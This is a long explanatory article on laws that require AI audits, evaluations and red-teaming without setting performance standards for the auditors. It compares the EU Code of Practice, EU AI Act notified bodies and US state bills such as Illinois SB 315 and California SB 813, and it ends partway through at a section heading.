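# When laws mandate AI safety checks without quality standards for the checkers

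## What a required check is, and what makes a checker good

In AI law, a required check is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, that someone has a legal duty to arrange. In an audit, the best-known kind, an examiner compares a system or organisation with stated expectations and reports how well it meets them. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Some laws instead require a tool, usually a content classifier, which is software that sorts text, images or other material into allowed and disallowed. A "checker" is whoever or whatever does any of this work, and a "mandate" is the legal duty to get the check or install the tool.

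Such mandates are spreading. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, and News From The States (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that by October 2026 California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits of AI. A mandate creates customers for checkers, but those customers may not care how good the check is so long as it satisfies the law. If they don't, checkers can win business by being cheaper or more lenient, and average quality falls in what is usually called a race to the bottom. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what the law specifies.

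### Three things a law can specify

A law can, for example, require a building's owner to have the lift inspected every year. It can also set a requirement for the lift itself, such as a load that the brakes must hold, and one for the inspector, such as finding nine out of ten planted defects in a trial. A legislature can write any one of these requirements without the others. An annual inspection under a strict brake rule is of little use if the inspector cannot recognise a worn brake, and the certificate looks the same whether or not the inspector can.

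New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the result. But after interviews with 17 practitioners and experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported in *Code & conduct* (2024) that auditors lacked clear standards for their role and practices.

Voluntary commitments can have the same gap. In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House on the oversight of their models. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already objected that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle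 conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. That is a stronger reason for caution about the remedy than about the description of the gap.

Requirements for the checked system are also hard to write. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) asked whether a system should pass at 50, 80 or 81 per cent, and against which expectations, and treated the matter as unsettled. Without such a requirement, even an excellent checker can only describe what it finds.

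### Qualification standards and performance standards

A rule about checkers can set a qualification standard, which defines what a checker must be or have, such as independence from the client, degrees, trained staff or written procedures. It can also set a performance standard, which defines how well a checker must do when tested, such as the share of known faults it must find.

Standards for a checker's qualifications are fairly easy to apply because officials can verify most qualifications from documents. But they describe the checker and not its work, and an independent firm with certified staff may still overlook serious faults. The drafters also have to anticipate every way a checker could come to depend on a client. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, is a current attempt at such a standard. In a hostile reading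 of AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argued that AEF-1 cannot address the subtler pressure on evaluators who hope for access to a company's next model and so have a reason to judge the current one leniently.

Credentials raise a further difficulty. Two professional associations already ran certificate programmes with training in AI auditing, and Faveri and colleagues expected more to follow. They feared that the issuers would compete by making training quicker and cheaper. A law requiring certified auditors would then only have shifted the competition from the auditors to the bodies that certify them. Faveri and colleagues therefore wanted policymakers to set minimum requirements for training and credentialing.

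A performance standard measures a checker's work directly, but it is only as good as the test it uses. The tester needs cases whose answers are known in advance, and checkers may learn to recognise those cases, or become good at finding the faults in the test while staying poor at finding others. This is a significant problem for AI. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology called it notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A test also measures ability but not candour, so a checker who finds every planted fault may still leave faults out of a report for a paying client.

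An audit can comply with a standard and still fail to serve its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, examines how a standard's design can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but don't achieve what its creators intended. Researchers call the resulting false assurance about an inadequate system "audit washing." In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

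### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the result

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional division of audits. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines it, or hires someone to, typically to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent organisation is engaged specifically to examine it. People use these terms inconsistently. The Ada Lovelace Institute classes an audit that a company commissions from an outside organisation as second-party, where many others would say third-party. Raji and colleagues concluded from such confusion that one should look at the actual arrangements. This seems right, because an outside checker may still depend on the company for its appointment, its fee and permission to publish.

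In AI, the company being checked usually chooses the checker. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), found problems that the developers then fixed. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a market in which developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) similarly observed that organisations that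 depend on each other were coming to negotiate the auditor's independence, methods and access to data.

Whoever chooses the auditor usually also pays, but not always. A regulator could pick the auditor and bill the company. Even then, the auditor may want to please the company if the company decides next year's fee.

If only the company sees the checker's report, a bad result puts little outside pressure on it to change anything. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a seller of hiring software, which controlled the publication of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA. Conflicting accounts of the findings followed. But publishing a full report on an advanced model could reveal trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone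 else.

### Recall and false positives

Two numbers measure how well a content classifier performs. Recall is the share of harmful items it finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 harmless ones, and can buy either of two classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
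| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Total flags | 10,940 | 1,599 |

Either product satisfies a rule that only requires companies to "use a classifier". B misses eight times as many harmful messages as A, but a company that pays people to review the flags may prefer it because it produces about a seventh as many. Harm is rare in this example, so A's 1 per cent error rate on harmless messages produces far more false flags than correct ones. Only about 9 per cent of A's flags are correct, compared with about 38 per cent of B's. A legislator who worries most about missed harm would want A, while one who worries about wrongful blocking might prefer B, but a rule without numbers leaves that decision to the buyer.

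A single measure is not enough either, because software that flags every message has perfect recall. Overall accuracy, the share of messages that the software sorts correctly, is an even worse measure. A scores 98.996 per cent, B scores 99.86 per cent, and a program that never flags anything scores 99.9 per cent. A legal minimum of 99 per cent accuracy would therefore exclude A but admit the program that flags nothing.

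The same two measures apply to human auditors. Recall is the share of real faults that they report, and the false positive rate is the share of sound items that they wrongly report as faulty. Outside a test with known answers, nobody knows how many real faults there were. A careless auditor's clean report on a dangerous system looks much like an excellent auditor's clean report on a safe one. This is one of the economic reasons to expect a race.

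### A race on price and a race on leniency

Checkers can lower their standards to win clients in two ways, which people often confuse. When checkers compete on price, they cut fees by spending fewer hours, using junior staff, or issuing template reports. Faults then go unreported because nobody looked for them, even if nobody intended a favourable result. When checkers compete on leniency, they attract clients with favourable conclusions, though they may still work thoroughly and charge high fees. Clients then engage in auditor shopping, choosing a checker because it is likely to give a favourable result. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the EU's audit rules, warns of this second danger, which it describes as audit washing by auditors who cater to their clients' interests. Brundage and colleagues proposed standard terms of engagement partly to prevent auditor shopping.

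The remedies also differ. Requiring a minimum number of hours would limit competition on price but do little about competition on leniency. If the company can't choose its auditor, the auditor has less reason to be lenient, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still skimp on the work.

### Where the worry comes from

The concern came to AI policy from older fields of auditing. Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and found clear precedent for companies compromising their auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. They saw a particular warning in companies' environmental, social and governance reporting, where it is often unclear what the auditor is auditing and certificates risk becoming empty claims.

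The best-known political version is a February 2024 speech by John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, which his office published as *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024). He argued that a clear baseline for auditing standards could prevent a race to the bottom in which "companies just hire the cheapest third-party auditors to check off requirements". This warning about price was a prediction, and he cited no case of it happening. *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, from Axios, reported the speech alongside the doubts of Nicola Morini Bianzino, then chief technology officer at the accounting firm EY, who did not know how an AI audit could technically serve as a certifying mark. If he was right, a demanding standard for auditors would have come too early, since nobody could have said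 what a good auditor does.

Hickenlooper and the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito followed the speech with a bill, the VET AI Act, in July 2024. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary specifications for checks on AI systems, according to *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper. An advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying the people and firms that carry out the checks. Even this bill would not require any company to hire an auditor who meets a standard. The senators reintroduced it in July 2025, and LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) lists it as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

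### What would count as evidence

Stronger evidence of a race among checkers would be clients leaving strict checkers for lenient ones after a bad result, checkers reporting fewer faults as more competitors enter the market, or a second inspector with no stake in the outcome finding faults that the first checker missed in the same items. Poor checks alone would not show a race, because checkers in a new trade may not yet have learned to do better, and a high pass rate may mean that the products are good. Evidence of a race on price would be fees and effort falling together while more of the approved products fail. Falling fees alone could reflect automation.

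The opposite finding is possible too. Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to help developers win government contracts and obtain insurance. If buyers and insurers do reward strictness, companies should pay for better checks than the law requires, and strict checkers should keep their clients. The evidence on these points comes from legal texts, economic models, a field experiment, statistical studies of inspection markets and histories of certification failures in other trades. The evidence on AI includes audits that companies have published under laws in force, and tests of classifiers and auditors on cases with known answers.

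## What laws on advanced AI models say about evaluators and red teams

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor. California and New York had considered the same requirement and dropped it, and the European Union relies on a voluntary code. Where these texts describe the checker at all, they set standards for its qualifications. None sets a performance standard, so no evaluator, auditor or red team has to prove in a test that it can find faults the testers already know about.

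### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the market. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor, since its explicit third-party audits fall under separate rules for high-risk systems. External evaluators appear instead in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published as one way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but many large developers signed. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the Code with American state bills, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in September 2025.

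When a signatory evaluates a new model, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must normally test it too. They need significant expertise in the risk at hand, experience of testing models, and sound information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Only the expertise and experience requirements affect how many dangers they are likely to find. To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Code does not specify whether an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer is financially dependent on it.

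The Code sets stricter requirements for the evaluations themselves than any of the American texts. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power and time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Where appropriate, they must also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Their methods must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. A company would struggle to defend a few hours of template testing under these rules. But the rules cover only method. An official could confirm from the file that a team used a large sample and ran its tests several times, and still not know whether the team would have noticed a dangerous ability. Someone would have to plant such an ability in a model and see how often evaluators found it.

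A signatory does not need external evaluators if its new model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe. It is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. After a failed search, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. *AI Audits* notes that it must also explain the missing results in its report to the EU's AI Office. A company could abuse this exemption by offering terms so poor that nobody qualified accepts. Without it, though, a company facing a release date might hire whoever was available, which would reward weak evaluators.

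The Code covers red teams in less detail. Testers who try to get past a model's safeguards are evaluating the model, so the rules on qualified teams cover them. For simulated attacks on the company's networks and buildings, the Code calls only for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate". Its glossary describes the attackers a company should worry about as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but the clause on red-teaming does not require a red team of similar skill or budget. The Code calls for outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and it leaves that judgement to the company.

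### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" developers, meaning those whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. According to the law firm Akerman, neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

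SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both once included an audit requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an annual independent audit from 2030 and specified the auditor's qualifications. *AI Audits* reports that an amendment of 2 September 2025 removed this requirement. One draft of the RAISE Act required an annual audit, a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor. The next draft had none of these, but it did require test logs detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Accounts differ on when New York removed the audit requirement. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state initially passed the requirement, then removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. *AI Audits* places the deletion earlier, between two drafts of the bill.

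The remaining duty is disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template. In the Illinois version, a large developer must describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet that duty by reporting that it used a weak evaluator, or none at all. Because it does not have to buy a check, the duty gives it no legal reason to buy a cheap one.

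### Illinois and Michigan

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, keeps the template and adds an audit requirement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty starts a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

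The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, the second phrase could cover a firm that once hired such a person, even if that person never works on the audit. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent yet. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) pointed out that the act creates no licence, certification or registry, and no board to discipline auditors who do poor work. If a developer hired a plainly incompetent auditor, the Attorney General could perhaps argue that the developer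 had broken the law, but would have little to measure "competence" against.

The independence rules are firmer. The developer and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules block the most direct way to buy a favourable report, but the developer still chooses the auditor every year and can replace a strict one without giving a reason.

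Even a good auditor may have little to find. Much of the audit compares the developer with a framework that the developer wrote, and a vague framework is easier to satisfy. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, required the auditor to identify passages too unclear to assess compliance. SB 315 does not include this in its list of what the report must contain. Publishing the framework offers some protection, because outsiders can at least see how little a developer has promised.

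Publication may also put some pressure on auditors. Their reports must describe the audit's methods, list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers could use these details to spot a superficial audit, unless the developer has redacted them as trade secrets or security risks. Illinois officials also receive the redacted copy, whereas HB 3506 would have let the Attorney General see the full report.

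Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in June 2025, resembles HB 3506. It would require annual audits by a firm that employs or contracts with experts in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models, which is a clearer standard than HB 3506's "reputable" auditor. The audits would have started in January 2026, but *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 overview by Transparency Coalition, does not list Michigan among the states with new auditing laws.

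### Independent verification organizations

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois, starting to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a process for a state agency to designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from then on, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

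The chaptered text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. Clients may pay reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Applicants must also name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency could test whether those methods work, but the law doesn't require it to. Once designated, an organization must report each year on its methods and funding, but not on how often it misses faults.

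Early versions of SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had private bodies certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. That presumption could have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case, so a developer has less to gain from a lenient audit.

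The legislature also removed a provision that might have raised quality. As late as July 2026, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a state commission that would publish standards for assessing AI systems. One set would have covered compliance with California law, and a more advanced set would have covered systems that substantially exceed the law's requirements. Both sets would have applied to systems and the assessment procedure, so a buyer could not have used them to identify which auditors find the most faults.

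AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors' conduct. Under the version that CalMatters summarises, a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit or take on work where a financial or business tie would impair its objectivity. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Illinois has no matching rule, so a firm that California has removed could still offer its services there, although the removal would be evidence against its competence.

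Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The coalition advised on the Illinois wording and testified for the California bills, so it has an interest in the outcome.

### Federal proposals

Under the VET AI Act, the federal standards agency would write its voluntary specifications and study the existing market for checks on AI. *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* (Nonnecke, 2024) explained that the study would cover assessors' capabilities, their methods and the demand for their work. Nonnecke supported vetting auditors but warned that early audits could set bad precedents. The agency had identified more than 50 types of bias, for example, so two auditors could both certify a system as checked for "bias" after looking for different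 things. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. It outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that suit them and burden their rivals.

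Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act while several technology trade groups opposed it, which gives this suspicion some support. But companies may also support a rule because they think it is right, and the endorsements alone don't establish their motive. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would answer part of the objection by exempting small rivals. Regulatory capture could still occur if the companies under examination help decide who is qualified to examine them. SB 813, for instance, requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside AI safety experts. These engineers have knowledge that is hard to replace, but they also have an interest in the result.

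### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Required check | Rule about the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, model evaluations | Published July 2025, voluntary | External evaluation, with exemptions | Qualification standard, plus rules on method |
| EU Code, security red-teaming | Published July 2025, voluntary | Red-teaming "as appropriate" | Silent |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | None; disclosure only | Silent |
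| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | None; disclosure only | Silent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Annual compliance audit | Qualification standard |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill from June 2025 | Annual compliance audit | Qualification standard |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | None | Qualification standard, which an agency will write |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; register due by January 2029 | None | Qualification standard, mainly on independence |
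| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | None | Study of licensing |
| VET AI Act | In Senate committee | None | Voluntary specifications and advice on certification |

These texts don't show how developers will choose their checkers. A developer that wants to impress large customers may hire the strictest evaluator available, even in California, where it need not hire one. Another may treat the Illinois audit as a formality and look for the lowest fee. The Illinois reports should show whom developers hire and, over several years, whether they change auditors after a bad report, but the act does not require anyone to publish the fee.

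### Reasons for leaving standards out

The most common reason is that the methods are immature. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the Illinois audit premature because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. The NYU center replied that the 2028 start leaves enough time to develop them. This is plausible for procedures and staff training, but less convincing for the "generally accepted" standards that the act relies on, because the act gives no public body the job of writing them.

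The California Chamber of Commerce used the same premise to oppose AB 1405. Citizen Portal reported that the Chamber's representative warned at a hearing that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". This is close to the race-to-the-bottom argument, but the Chamber concluded that the state should wait. Waiting makes sense if registration would lead buyers to trust bad auditors, but it makes less sense once another law requires audits, because companies will then hire auditors whether or not anyone has vetted them.

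Cost is a second reason, though the Illinois audit should place little burden on small developers because it applies only above $500 million in revenue. The Code's drafters likewise assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face its systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Vetting also costs the state money. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that running the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Larger companies complain more about duplication. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because they would add a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by telling the agency to accept audits prepared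 for similar rules elsewhere where practicable. *AI Audits* also suggests a political motive, which is that bills pass more easily without an audit clause.

The third reason is flexibility. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A pass mark for evaluators written into a 2026 statute might be outdated by 2028, but a legislature can leave the number to a body that revises it. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, and SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly. The agency could include a test on known cases among those criteria and change the test when evaluators or models outgrow it.

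## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems regulate the checker in much more detail than the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or any of the American laws. They use a procedure from EU product law called conformity assessment, in which the maker of a product such as a lift or a pacemaker must show that the product meets the legal requirements before selling it. Depending on the product, the maker either does the assessment alone or goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for the work. Many notified bodies are commercial firms that compete for clients, so they could try to attract them by charging less or being less strict. But they can only do so for systems that must go to a notified body, and most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk do not require one.

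### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. In the first case, EU law already requires an outside check of the product, and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. Many medical devices fall into this group. In the second case, the system's purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

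The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can still decide that a system in one of these eight areas is not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. For example, the system may only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider does not need outside approval, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

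In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to abolish the database entry. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reported objections from the EU's data protection authorities and the consumer organisation BEUC. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, also argued that a company's decision to exempt its system should not stay purely internal. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the entry but no longer requires a summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. Outsiders can see that a company has exempted its system and which legal condition it relied on, but only an authority can demand the reasoning.

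### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Annex VI describes self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The provider first verifies that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. It also confirms that the development process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, and nobody outside the company has to see the documentation before the system goes on sale.

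Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, and it can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and made a reasoned request.

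If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for products. It then audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail.

As written, this is a serious examination that goes well beyond the compliance audit in Illinois, but its depth depends heavily on the examiner. The body starts from documents the provider wrote. It must run its own tests only if it finds the provider's tests inadequate, so a body that is easily satisfied will never have to run any.

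### A hiring system and a biometric system under Article 43

Article 43 sets out which procedure applies. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs must use internal control under Article 43(2). The software falls under Annex III, which covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, and the company could hardly claim an exemption, since ranking people on personal details will normally count as profiling. The procedure is the same regardless of how many applicants the software ranks or whether the company has sold biased software before.

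The company must test its software against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. These must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the company chooses them and judges whether the software has met them. It could also hire an outside auditor, but the procedure gives it no legal advantage for doing so. An employer using the same software in New York City would need an independent bias audit.

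Software that picks out known faces in a stadium crowd, where national law permits it, is remote biometric identification, which comes under the biometrics heading in Annex III. That heading does not cover software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. The assessment procedure depends on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards, European technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that has fully applied suitable standards may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must normally go to a notified body. The Commission can also write "common specifications" where standards are missing, and a provider that applies those has the same choice.

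If the provider intends the software for police or immigration authorities, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body in the Annex VII procedure. A commercial notified body could still assess the same code when a stadium buys it.

AI in products such as medical devices goes through the conformity assessment procedure that already applies to the product. If a notified body must assess the device, that body also checks whether the AI meets the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

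| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| CV-ranking software | The provider |
| Stadium face recognition, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body that the provider chooses |
| Stadium face recognition, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Police face recognition, standards missing or only partly applied | A market surveillance authority |
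| AI in a medical device that needs a notified body | The notified body for the device |
| AI in cars, aircraft, trains or machinery | Whoever the law for that sector names |

### Who chooses and who pays

A provider that needs a notified body may ordinarily choose any of them and pays its fee. Raji and colleagues found that this arrangement had compromised auditors in other fields. The Act limits auditor shopping in two ways. A provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Read literally, this prevents it from taking a refused application unchanged to another body, though it could revise the application and try again. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, so the next body should at least know about the refusal.

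These rules take effect only after a provider has applied to a body. Before applying, the provider can compare bodies by price, speed and reputation for strictness. If it chooses a lenient one, it may never be refused, and the bodies would then have no refusal to share with each other.

Since July 2026, different rules have applied to some systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs assessment by a notified body, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly.

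This separates choosing the assessor from paying for the assessment, but only for a small group of systems. Most AI in regulated products falls outside that group, and systems that providers assess themselves never reach this stage. The main candidates are biometric tools, such as an emotion recognition service that a large developer builds on its own model.

### What the Act demands of notified bodies

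Articles 28 to 39 govern how an organization becomes a notified body and how it can lose that status. Each member state must have a notifying authority, which assesses applicants and monitors them afterwards. The authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it supervises, and the officials who assess an application may not decide on it. An applicant usually supports its case with accreditation, a formal recognition of competence from a national accreditation body, but it can submit other documents instead. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if there is no accreditation certificate.

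The main requirements are in Article 31. Here is what each of them, and each means of enforcing them, can reveal about the faults that a body misses:

| Rule | What it requires | What it reveals about missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ties to the provider, its competitors or others with an economic interest in the system | Nothing directly, though it removes a motive for overlooking faults |
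| No consultancy | No advisory work that could conflict with independent judgement | Nothing directly, for the same reason |
| Competent staff | Permanent access to people with experience of the relevant kinds of AI | Nothing directly, though such people should find more |
| Insurance | Liability cover, unless the state bears the liability | Possibly something, if insurers charge careless bodies more |
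| Monitoring | Files open to the notifying authority on request | Something, if the authority re-examines the systems in the files |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Loss of status for a body that no longer meets its obligations | Something, but only after a failure has come to light |

The first four are qualification standards, and monitoring and suspension are mainly ways of enforcing them. The Act contains no performance standard for notified bodies, so neither authorities nor providers have a figure for how much a body misses.

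The rules are still worth having, and they are stricter than the Illinois wording. The ban on consultancy stops a body from certifying a system it helped to design, and the staffing rule should exclude a firm that has never worked with AI. But the rules leave some commercial pressure in place, because Article 31 does not limit how much of a body's income may come from a single client or require providers to change bodies after a number of years.

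An authority could learn more about a notified body than the Act requires. It can request any file, including the provider's documentation, and could have its own experts repeat the examination. Notified bodies must also report every certificate they grant or refuse under Annex VII, so an authority could compare refusal rates, although a body with few refusals may be lenient or may attract well-prepared clients. The Commission must investigate when it has reason to doubt a body's competence, and it can suspend the body if the member state does not act.

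A test on known cases might not need a new law. A body that meets the relevant harmonised standards for conformity assessment bodies is presumed to satisfy Article 31, and a future standard could include such a test. The European Commission has also promised guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies, and those guidelines could recommend a test.

Article 34 also requires notified bodies to avoid "unnecessary burdens" for providers. They must take account of the provider's size and the complexity of its system, with particular attention to costs for the smallest firms, while keeping the rigour that compliance requires. Both requirements are reasonable, since a ten-person company should not have to produce the paperwork of a multinational. But clients can easily see burdens and complain about them, while a loss of rigour may go unnoticed for years. Without a measure of rigour,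 a lenient body could describe its shortcuts as proportionate, and an authority would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Harmonised standards and their delay

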